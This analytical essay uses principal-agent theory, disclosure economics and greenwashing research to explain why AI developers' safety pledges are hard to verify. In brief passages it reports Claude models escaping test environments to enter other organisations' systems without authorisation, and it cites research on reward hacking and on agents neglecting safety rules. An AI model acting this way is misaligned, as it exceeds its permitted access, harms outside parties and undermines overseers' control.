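# Promises That Cannot Be Checked: What Contract Theory and Corporate Greenwashing Teach About AI Developers' Safety Commitments

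## Why some promises cannot be checked

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make public promises about safety. Many of these promises are voluntary, and the companies choose much of the wording. Suppose a developer promises to publish a report on the tests of its next model by 1 March and to invest adequately in safety. On 2 March, anyone can check online whether the report is there. But an outsider can never show that the investment fell short, because the promise doesn't specify an amount. The developer could spend a tenth of its budget on safety or a thousandth and call either sum adequate.

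Real pledges mix promises that can be checked with promises that cannot. Sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in France, and also to assign "sufficient resources" to the work and "continually invest" in their ability to do it. A company that had published no policy when the French summit opened would have visibly broken its promise. It is hard to imagine a similar moment when outsiders could see that a company had failed to assign "sufficient resources".

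A promise can be easy to check without being important. A developer that promises to publish a safety report on 1 March can keep its word with a thin one, but the staff and money it devotes to safety probably do more to determine whether the model is safe. A company that wants a clean record therefore has a reason to keep the promises people can check and put less effort into the rest. Economists study this pattern as the multitask problem.

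Most of the vocabulary for describing promises that cannot be checked comes from contract theory, the study of how agreements handle conflicting interests. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel economics prize for their work on it. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) explains that the problem arises when the parties want different things and one of them cannot fully observe what the other does. In car insurance, for example, full cover would cause no harm if every driver were careful regardless of cover, or if the insurer could see each careless act. When neither is true, the insurer has to leave some of the loss with the driver.

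| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The party that wants something done | The public, which wants safe AI |
| Agent | The party that does it and knows more about how | An AI developer |
| Observable | The other party can see it | A client sees that a consultant coasted |
| Verifiable | Someone can also prove it to an outsider, such as a court or auditor | The publication date of a test report |
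| Process commitment | A promise to carry out an activity, whatever it achieves | "We will form a safety committee" |
| Outcome metric | A measure of the result that people care about | Tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted |
| Process label | A certificate that an organisation follows set procedures, without a finding on its results | A certificate for an environmental management system |
| Assurance | An independent practitioner's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, on whether a claim meets stated criteria | An accounting firm's opinion on a company's emissions figures |

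A client who watches a consultant put little effort into a project may still be unable to prove it to a judge. With safety promises, the public is usually worse off than that client because it cannot see the developer's conduct either. An unverifiable commitment is a public promise whose breach outsiders cannot establish. Calling a promise unverifiable does not accuse the developer of breaking it. A developer that promises adequate investment in safety may be spending heavily, but one that spends almost nothing can make the same promise just as easily, so outsiders learn very little from it about which kind of developer they are dealing with.

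### Vague words, hidden conduct, late results

If an auditor with complete access to a company still could not tell whether it had kept a promise, the promise cannot be checked because of its wording. For example, an AI developer's accounts would show how much it spent on safety, but not whether that amount was "sufficient".

A promise can be vague for honest reasons, because parties often cannot spell out in advance what they should do in circumstances nobody has met yet. Hart built his theory of incomplete contracts on that fact. The Seoul signatories gave a similar reason, saying that the science was still changing, so their approaches might change too, and that they would explain any changes in public. Hart recognized that when a contract cannot settle what to do, it must settle who decides. Under the Seoul text, the developer mostly decides. Each company sets the thresholds beyond which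 a risk becomes intolerable, with "input from trusted actors", and continues only if its own assessment puts the remaining risk below them. A note at the end of the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. This calls for precise wording but leaves open who would do the assessing.

Outsiders cannot check even a precisely worded promise if they cannot see the conduct it covers. An AI developer might promise that before its own staff begin using any model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test came first, because they do not know when staff begin using a model. Volkswagen faced an exact legal limit on nitrogen oxides, but it fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests, which did not measure ordinary driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40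 times the permitted amount.

Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a developer guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would also help a thief. The Seoul signatories therefore promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree, and said they would share more with governments and other trusted parties. The exception is reasonable, but it lets each company make the initial decision about what stays private. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and data policy, wanted legal powers to compel access to models, training data and documentation, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

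Other promises are clearly worded and the conduct behind them is open, but their results come too late to judge, or never come. A company that pledges net-zero emissions by 2050 cannot miss that target before 2050, and by then the executives who announced it will have retired. Promises to prevent a catastrophe are even harder to check, because a developer can avoid one through either care or luck. Suppose a careless developer runs a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one runs 0.1%. The careless developer has about a 95% chance of five years without catastrophe, and the careful one about 99.5%. Five such years therefore raise the odds that a developer is careful by a factor of only about 1.05.

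Smaller failures happen more often, so they provide more information if somebody reports them. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such incidents are evidence about results, but this evidence depends heavily on the developer's willingness to disclose it.

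A conditional promise can stay untested. The Seoul signatories committed that, "in the extreme," they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. If no company ever concludes that it has reached that point, nobody learns whether the commitment would have held.

The promise "We will invest adequately in safety" is hard to check because "adequately" is vague, the budget is private, and the benefit may be a disaster that does not happen. These problems need different remedies. More precise wording would not give outsiders access to the budget, and an auditor with access would still struggle to judge whether the spending was "adequate".

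### Greenwashing and the words made from it

Environmental promises have the same defects and a much longer history. Greenwashing is communication that makes a firm's environmental conduct look better than it is. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment. The hotels saved money on laundry and often did little else about waste. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay from January 2023, includes this account but also quotes an Investopedia definition that dates the term to the 1960s. The 1980s date looks right for the word, since *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives it too, though the practice is certainly older.

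The towel card is an awkward example because reusing towels does save water, as the card says. If the card misleads, it does so through what the hotel leaves out. This is one reason accusations of greenwashing are hard to settle and no single definition is generally accepted. TerraChoice, an environmental consultancy, published a list of greenwashing "sins" in 2007. Only one of them, outright falsehood, is a lie in the ordinary sense. The others included vagueness, missing proof and a narrow focus on one good attribute.

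Much of the research on the subject draws on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, in which companies publish information on matters such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and the make-up of their boards. Rating firms turn this information into scores, which investors use to choose shares. A company can earn credit in some ratings for disclosing information about a risk, not only for managing it. ESG reporting is useful for studying AI promises because it covers many companies and many years of pledges, and because carbon pledges, at least, can be compared with a physical quantity.

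The technology industry has borrowed the "-washing" suffix twice, with different meanings. "AI washing" means overstating how much artificial intelligence a product contains. Some accounts trace the term to the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, in 2019. The research firm Gartner (2017) had already used it in a press release, though it is unclear whether Gartner invented it. Gartner compared the practice to greenwashing and complained that more than 1,000 vendors said they sold AI or used it in their products.

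"Safetywashing" refers to misleading claims that an AI company or project is safe or takes safety seriously. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Scholl expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as helping with it when they did not. Scholl also guessed that the hotel cards do slightly more good than harm, and was sure that some of the people who put them up are sincere. *Beware safety-washing* gave more concrete examples, such as a company that builds a safety team and features it in publicity but gives it little power. This is another case of hidden conduct, because outsiders can count the team's members but cannot see how much influence it has. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, later applied the word to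 research benchmarks, where a rising "safety" score may reflect little more than a more capable model.

AI washing and greenwashing can both take the form of an empty pledge. Elsayed's classification of AI washing includes companies that publish an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. The environmental equivalent is a sustainability pledge from a firm that doesn't change its practices. In Elsayed's account, both kinds of washing thrive because outsiders struggle to verify technical claims.

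### Pledges without a contract

Developers make their main promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Governments have also gathered joint pledges from companies. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included testing before release and investing in security. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 made the safety framework the central promise. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, internal checks, external audits and board oversight.

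Contract theory fits these documents badly in one respect. The public has no contract with an AI developer, and the developer writes its own terms. In Holmström's models, an employer designs the pay scheme and can change it if the results disappoint. The public sets no pay scheme for OpenAI or Google, so it is unclear who could use advice to an employer about how strong to make the incentives. The likely cause of vagueness is also different. Contracts between two wary parties usually have gaps where the parties could not foresee something or agree on it, but a company that drafts its own pledge, or negotiates it with a friendly government, may leave something out because it prefers to.

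In place of a contract, developers face pressure from customers, investors, employees, and the threat of regulation. President Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding" and argued that the signatories would police each other because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This is partly right, since a company that causes a visible disaster will suffer for it. But a developer that quietly skips a test feels no such pressure if nothing goes wrong. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), several experts doubted that self-policing was enough, and some objected to the accord's broad language. The signatories themselves acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

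Corporate sustainability is the closer match, since a company that announces a climate target also writes its own terms for a public it has no contract with. But a reader of *Beware safety-washing* objected in a comment that people can look at a company's emissions or its treatment of animals, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The objection is strong for carbon and weaker for the social side of ESG, where measurement is often poor. It still suggests that remedies that relied on counting tonnes of carbon may not carry over to AI, where there may be nothing equivalent to count. Researchers can also compare thousands of companies with climate pledges, but only a handful of developers build frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, so one company's behaviour can swing any average.

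Four questions therefore need evidence. When somebody rewards the measured part of a job, how much less effort do people put into the unmeasured part? Do companies choose vague words to escape blame, or because they do not yet know what they will need to do? When a company misses a precise public target, does anyone penalize it? Do firms with certified procedures get better results than firms without certification?

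Counting broken promises can also penalize AI developers for being specific. An auditor can record a breach only if a promise was precise enough to break, so the developer with the most specific commitments may have the longest list of failures, while a rival that promised only to "invest" may have no recorded failures. Remedies such as outcome metrics, independent assurance and legal rules on claims should therefore be judged by whether they make broken promises easier to detect without encouraging developers to promise less.

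## The multitask model of measured and unmeasured work

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardised tests hardly captured. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this dispute mathematically and found conditions under which the opponents are right and a flat salary is better than any bonus. They also found that the case for a bonus gets stronger when effort on one part of the job makes the other parts easier.

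In most earlier models, the agent had a single task. A bonus made the agent work harder but also made pay depend more on luck, and the employer balanced the two effects. By that reasoning, bonuses should be much more common than they are. When the agent has several tasks, a bonus for one also changes how much time the agent spends on the others, which can be a reason to pay no bonus even when the employer can measure that task well.

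### Deriving the best reward

In this example, the school is the principal and a teacher is the agent. The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures, and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂), and the teacher bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂), the money value of the time and strain. The school sees only a score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². It pays a salary β plus a reward a₁, the incentive strength, for each point of the score.

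The teacher dislikes risk, and r measures how much. A higher a₁ makes pay vary more with luck, and under the preferences that Holmström and Milgrom assume, the risk is as bad for the teacher as losing ½ra₁²σ² of salary. Pay is linear, rising by the same amount with each point. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that this is the best form of pay when an agent works steadily over a period and can watch the results accumulate.

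Teachers on a flat salary still teach, and the model allows for this by assuming that the agent enjoys work up to a point. The first hours of work therefore make the agent better off even without extra pay.

The salary β only moves money between the two sides, so the best a₁ maximises their total surplus, B − C − ½ra₁²σ².

We can find it by starting with the teacher's choice of effort. C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of t₁ and t₂. The teacher adds effort on basic skills until C₁ = a₁, and effort on higher-order thinking until C₂ = 0, because nobody pays for that effort. A second subscript shows how a marginal cost changes with effort. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, so the tasks compete when C₁₂ is positive.

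Suppose the school wants one more unit of t₁. The extra unit raises the marginal cost of t₂ by C₁₂, so the teacher cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring that cost back to zero. The cut lowers the marginal cost of t₁ by C₁₂²/C₂₂. The school must therefore raise a₁ by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ to get the extra unit.

The school gains B₁ from the additional work on basic skills and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the work it displaces. The teacher's effort costs a₁ more, and the cost of risk goes up by rσ²a₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂). At the best reward the net gain equals the added costs:

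B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ = a₁ + rσ²a₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for a₁ gives

**a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]**

The formula holds when the agent puts some effort into both tasks. Its numerator is the value of one more unit of measured work, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Its denominator grows with the noise, σ², and the agent's risk aversion. A better test would reduce σ² and strengthen the case for a bonus, but it would not change the numerator. Even with a perfect test, the best reward is below B₁ whenever the tasks compete.

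### A worked example

These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂, and let rσ² = 1. The term ½t₁t₂ makes the tasks compete, with C₁₂ = ½, and the last two terms make the agent willing to do some of each task unpaid. A unit of measured work is worth 1 to the principal. The table gives the total surplus when a unit of unmeasured work is worth 1 and when it is worth 3.

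| Reward a₁ | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Surplus if B₂ = 1 | Surplus if B₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 3.43 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.04 | 2.71 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If both kinds of work are worth the same, the best reward for measured work is about 0.29. If the tasks did not compete (C₁₂ = 0), it would be 0.50, so a principal who overlooked the competition would pay too much. Paying the full value of measured work, 1.00, drives unmeasured effort to zero, even though this agent would willingly do some unmeasured work without pay.

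When unmeasured work is worth 3, the best reward is about −0.29, which means the school would fine teachers for good test scores. This makes little sense in practice, since a teacher could avoid the fine by letting scores drop. Holmström and Milgrom point out that when an agent can lower the measure at no cost, the best reward in such a case is zero. Paying 0.29 instead cuts the surplus from 3.33 to 3.05.

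A principal who watched only the test scores would not notice that loss. As the reward increases from zero to 0.29, measured effort rises from 0.67 to 1.05. The agent works harder overall, and the test scores improve.

### When a flat fee beats any bonus

Commercial clients often offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, but homeowners rarely do, even though renovations are often delayed and the clause would be easy to write. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to how well each client can measure quality. A commercial client can specify standards and check them, while a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail.

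Their Proposition 1 covers the extreme version of this case. Suppose the builder's cost depends only on total hours, and the builder is content to work up to, say, 40 hours for a flat fee. Suppose also that a job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner, however fast it is. With a flat fee, the builder works the 40 hours and does not mind how those hours are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for the best split.

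If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder spends every hour on speed, because it takes the same effort as care and pays more. The job is then worthless. A penalty for speed also fails, because the builder then spends no time on it and the homeowner gets at best 40 hours of care alone. The flat fee already allowed that split, along with better ones. The argument does not depend on the builder's attitude to risk, so a flat fee is best even when the builder does not mind risk.

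The conclusion is so extreme because the hours are perfectly interchangeable, so a tiny bonus moves all of them. In the worked example, the tasks compete less fully, and a small bonus shifts only some of the effort. Holmström and Milgrom themselves mention a rival explanation for the renovation story. Homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a deadline clause.

### Precise measures of the wrong thing

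A test score at least measures something the school wants. Other measures also go up when the agent does something useless or harmful. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that when pay is based on a measure that differs from the principal's real objective, the result generally falls short of the ideal, even if the agent does not mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

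Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, illustrates the point with two activities. Both raise the measure equally, but only one has any value, and he calls the other manipulation. Suppose each activity costs half the square of the effort put into it. If the principal pays 1 per unit measured, the agent puts one unit of effort into each. The useful unit is worth 1 and the two together cost 1, so the surplus is zero. The best reward is ½, which yields a surplus of ¼, half of what the principal could get by paying for the useful activity alone, even though the measure contains no noise.

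Holmström's real-world example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which checked daily how many products its branch managers sold to customers. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank's count of accounts was still accurate. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Holmström thinks the damage to its reputation cost it far more.

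Managers had an informal version of this idea long before the models. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates an essay first published in 1975. One of its cases is an insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims payments by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they got too little but mostly kept quiet when they got too much, so new staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The same thing could happen with any count of complaints or incidents that only one kind of mistake produces.

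Kerr added a list of follies in 1995. Managers hope that staff will report bad news early, but they reward good news. They also hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. Both could easily happen at a company deciding when to release an AI model. Kerr also noticed that voters say they want detailed plans but punish candidates who explain where the money will come from, so politicians offer goals too vague to offend anyone.

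Some of the reward systems Kerr called fouled up may not be mistakes. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and can have good reasons to reward behaviour that seems to conflict with their stated hopes. Kerr also listed hypocrisy among the causes, since some people who reward A wanted A all along. For example, an investor who praises caution may pay for speed because they prefer it.

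### Remedies other than the size of the bonus

Holmström complains that Kerr's essay offers few alternatives. The multitask model offers several, because an employer who wants more unmeasured work can either make that work more rewarding or make the competing work less rewarding, most simply by cutting the bonus on the measured task.

An employer can also restrict competing activities. Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer who can ban a private activity during working hours but cannot ration it, as with personal phone calls. For a given bonus, the employer should ban an activity if the time the agent would spend on it would be worth more in the job. The banned activities need not be the least valuable ones, because the decision depends on how far the agent would overdo each one. The employer should also ban more activities as the bonus gets weaker. A salesperson on commission can therefore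 have more freedom than an official on a fixed salary, who works under many rules. Holmström argues that such rules are often a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well, although people usually see them as a sign that an organisation is failing.

Employers can also group tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure. In the model, one person should take the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak bonuses, and another should take those that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, even if the two people are identical. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of one teacher who concentrates on mathematics scores and earns bonuses for them, while a colleague on a plain salary covers the rest. Holmström and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely employers can divide work. A factory worker on piece rates can nearly always work faster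 by taking less care, and no job description can assign speed and care to different people.

A third possibility is to change who owns the long-run asset. Someone who runs a restaurant for a chain can raise this month's sales by letting the place deteriorate. If that person owns the restaurant, they bear the loss in its value, so a strong reward for sales becomes much less dangerous. The reward even becomes necessary, because an owner with no stake in current sales would protect the asset too much.

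Fast food fits this account. At the time of the paper, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit.

Holmström and Milgrom also cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where it was hard to measure what each person sold. This supports the theory but does not test any one remedy separately. The employed staff did not own the customer relationships, and their employers could also stop them from selling rivals' products, so the finding supports both the argument about ownership and the argument about restrictions.

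Finally, an employer can rely on judgement, promising a bonus for careful work that a manager can observe but a court cannot verify. The promise is believable if both sides expect to keep working together. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that better objective measures can justify giving more weight to such judgements, because they make the relationship more valuable and the firm then has more to lose by breaking its promise.

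### An AI developer as the agent

Outsiders can measure when a developer releases a model and the safety test scores it publishes. They cannot easily measure its security culture, such as whether engineers report their own mistakes, or how cautiously its staff use a new model before it is announced. If these activities compete for the same staff and time, stronger rewards for release speed or published tests will draw effort away from the work that is harder to measure.

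Oil drilling provides a similar real case. Holmström thinks pressure for measurable results in BP's exploration business was probably one of many causes of the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Briefly delaying the repair of a backup system seems to carry almost no risk, so a manager trying to meet a target can easily put the repair off. AI developers face many similar decisions, such as whether to rerun a test after a late change to a model.

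*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI systems, treating the trained model as the agent and its developer as the principal. The result is about what a model neglects when its evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter, so it cannot show how the developer behaves.

The multitask model does not fit companies in several respects. The first is pay, since a developer faces outside pressure instead of receiving a wage and a bonus. Holmström argues that the hope of promotion distorts effort much as a bonus does, because employees work on whatever their superiors notice. A developer trying to impress investors is in a similar position, so its effort is probably distorted too.

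The advice to weaken a harmful bonus is harder to apply to AI developers. An organisation that ranks developers by their published tests can increase the reward for testing, but it cannot reduce what the market pays for speed. A regulator could reduce it somewhat with a restriction, such as a compulsory waiting period between the end of testing and release. This would make rushing less profitable and could be enforced without measuring caution. The model also treats the measures as fixed, whereas a developer that writes its own promises has some influence over what outsiders can measure.

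The developer also has more than one principal. Customers want a capable model soon, and the public would bear much of the damage from a serious accident, so the two groups could want different rewards even if they agreed on every fact about the developer. Suppose that in the worked example the measured task is release speed and the unmeasured one is caution. A customer who values them equally would choose a reward of 0.29. Members of the public who value caution three times as much would choose zero, and by their valuation the customer's choice lowers the surplus from 3.33 to 3.05.

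There is also sometimes more than one agent, because other companies adapt a developer's model for their own products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this arrangement and finds that weak safety rules imposed only on the downstream companies can make the final product less safe.

Separating jobs is partly feasible. A developer can have a safety team whose pay and promotion do not depend on release dates. That team would also need the power to delay a release, or its caution would change very little. But the engineers who build a model also decide every day how careful to be with it, and a developer cannot give those decisions to anyone else.

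Ownership is harder still. A developer's reputation is a long-run asset that it has reason to protect, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Legal liability could make the company pay for some of that harm, but only up to what the company is worth.

The most important doubt is whether the tasks compete at all. If effort on published tests makes internal caution easier, C₁₂ is negative and the warning is reversed, because rewarding the tests then increases caution too. In the worked example, with both tasks worth 1, changing C₁₂ from ½ to −½ raises the best reward from 0.29 to 0.86. With C₁₂ at −½, raising the reward from zero to 0.86 increases unmeasured effort from 2.00 to 2.57.

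Holmström and Milgrom found that complementarity has this effect only when it is in the agent's costs, not in the benefits. Customers may value a powerful model more if it is also safe, but that does not lower the developer's cost of being cautious. Software built for published tests might lower it if staff can also use the software to check a model before they start working with it. But if the same few specialists have to drop their internal checks to write the public report, the two tasks compete.

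Research on AI systems does not settle which is more common. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tested AI agents and found that higher task completion rates went with lower adherence to safety rules. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of such agents' failures, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Both papers describe how finished systems behave, whereas C₁₂ concerns a company's cost of working on two things at once.

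Release speed almost certainly competes with caution, since caution often means waiting. Published tests may or may not compete with caution, and this may well differ between a large developer with staff to spare and a small one without. The model therefore gives a fairly strong reason to worry about rewarding speed, but a much weaker reason to worry about rewarding published tests.

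## Models of why firms choose vague or partial promises

In the multitask model, the measures are given in advance. An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when a developer chooses the measures through its own promises.

Suppose an AI developer wants to make one public promise, either to publish a safety report by 1 March or to test every model before its own staff start using it. Both promises would earn the same praise, and each would cost 3 to keep. If outsiders catch the developer breaking its promise, it loses 10. They would notice a missing report with probability 0.9 but a skipped internal test with probability only 0.1.

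Failing to publish the report would cost the developer 9 on average, so it would publish at a cost of 3. Skipping the tests would cost only 1 on average, so it would skip them. The developer therefore prefers to promise the tests and not run them, which costs it 2 less than promising and publishing the report.

Raising the penalty to 20 does not change the developer's behavior, because the expected penalty for skipping the tests is still only 2. The developer starts to test only when the penalty exceeds 30, or when the chance of detection rises above 0.3 with the penalty still at 10. Missed climate targets provide some evidence of how large such penalties are in practice.

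Vague wording can also lower the chance of detection. *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions in companies' privacy policies, points out that a company can write "we may share data with partners" and share data with advertisers without contradicting itself. Earlier research it cites found that companies use such language to keep their options open, and sorted it into conditions, generalisations, words like "may", and loose quantities.

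The example assumes that both promises earn equal praise, but a sceptical public has good reason to praise them differently. Testing costs 3 whether or not anybody watches. If an auditor could watch for free, a developer that intended to test would lose nothing by agreeing, so only a developer that planned to skip the tests would gain by refusing. A public that reasoned this way would give less praise to an unaudited promise, and if the difference were more than 2, the developer would promise the report instead.

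### Why vagueness should not work

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised this reasoning into what economists call unravelling. Suppose a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about the number, but may say as little as it likes. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty.

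Sellers with less to offer cannot use vague claims to pass as better ones for long. Suppose that sellers with 40 apples and sellers with 60 are equally common, and both write "at least 40". Buyers will pay for 50, the average. A seller with 60 can earn more by stating the number, and once those sellers do so, buyers know that "at least 40" means 40. Any group that shares a vague label breaks up in the same way, because its best member always gains by being more specific. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never return, the seller with the most to gain from misleading them.

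Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who may report any range of possibilities that includes the truth. If the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should assume the product barely meets it.

If safety promises worked like this, no developer would gain by promising "adequate" investment. A developer that spent a tenth of its budget on safety would publish the figure and open its accounts. One that spent a twentieth would do the same, to avoid being mistaken for one that spent nothing. The public would then assume that any developer that still promised "adequate" investment spent almost nothing.

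Companies do publish vague promises, so at least one of the argument's conditions must often fail. It requires that:

- the company knows the facts, and its audience knows that it does;
- the company can prove the facts at little or no cost;
- outsiders would catch any lie;
- the audience can tell when the company has left something out;
- the audience assumes the worst about whatever is missing;
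- any improvement in the audience's opinion benefits the company.

Proving a claim often takes a lot of time or money. Grossman remarked that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical school before explaining a contribution to ulcer research. The doctor could easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could check what "best" means. Grossman concluded that governments have no need to compel disclosure when it is free, but warned that this result fails when disclosure is costly.

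*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that companies may still disclose everything, despite the cost, when very bad outcomes are common enough, because silence then makes a company look terrible. An AI developer might likewise find even expensive disclosure worthwhile if the public believed that a silent developer could well be hiding a disaster.

Limited attention also weakens the argument. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes the unreported facts are less favourable, but still learns less than the salesman could have told them. Similarly, a developer that ran fifty safety tests could report only the five most favourable results if its summary had room for five.

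The audience may also have only a few options, such as buying a product or not. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies such cases, where a company can sometimes withhold information even from a fully rational audience. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers buy if they expect at least 0.4. If no company reveals its quality, customers expect 0.5 and buy from all of them. A company with quality 0.9 has no reason to prove it, because it makes the sale anyway, and its silence helps a company with quality 0.1 make sales too, because customers can't tell the two apart. A government that can only permit or block a model's release may face the same problem.

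### Silence that could mean ignorance

Unravelling also fails when a company might have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without helping competitors. One answer is that investors do not know whether a manager has a forecast. A manager with a good forecast can disclose it, but a manager without one cannot prove that, so a manager with a bad forecast can pretend not to have one.

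Suppose that quality again varies evenly between 0 and 1, that disclosure is free, and that a quarter of companies have no evidence about their own quality. Bertomeu and colleagues' equation for the cut-off then implies that companies with evidence stay silent if their quality is below one third.

Half of all companies stay silent. Half of the silent ones have no evidence, and their average quality is ½. The others are hiding evidence, and their average quality is ⅙. A rational audience therefore values every silent company at ⅓. This overvalues a company that knows its quality is 0.1 and, on average, undervalues companies that truly have no evidence. Even if only 1% of companies had no evidence, informed companies with quality below about 0.09 would still stay silent.

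The arithmetic would be the same if a quarter of AI developers had evidence but could not publish it for security reasons, because Bertomeu and colleagues treat a lack of evidence as an infinitely high cost of disclosure. Developers with poor results could then claim security reasons too, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two groups apart.

A company can also hide part of a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) discusses a sender who presents a short trading record in place of a longer one with more bad returns. This works because the audience does not know when the record began. An AI developer that ran a test five times could report only the last two runs.

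A promise to run a named test by a set date, and to publish the result whatever it is, would make it much harder for a developer to hide a bad result. It is only a process commitment, but after the deadline the developer could not claim to have no result without admitting that it had broken its promise.

### Punishing half-truths

Many companies publish their good news and leave out the bad. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as this selective disclosure. Their definition is narrower than everyday usage because it covers only cases where every statement the company makes is true. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when it had installed the equipment on only 3 of 26 ships. Those three ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

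Another example is a US government programme that let electric utilities report emissions cuts from individual projects without reporting their total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions but their actual emissions rose, while utilities outside the programme cut theirs.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two projects. Each succeeds with a probability that everyone knows, which is in effect the company's reputation. The company may not learn how each project turned out, and it can hide a result but not invent one. If it reports one success and nothing about the other project, an activist investigates and runs a damaging campaign if it finds a hidden failure. The activist does not punish failure itself or complete silence.

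The penalty matters only to a company that knows of one success and one failure. The table applies the model's formulas to two invented companies in that position, with success rates of 50% and 80%. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and each company had an even chance of learning each result. Each figure is the value investors place on the projects minus the expected penalty, which is either 0 or 1.

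| What the company reports | 50% company, no penalty | 50% company, penalty of 1 | 80% company, no penalty | 80% company, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The success only | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
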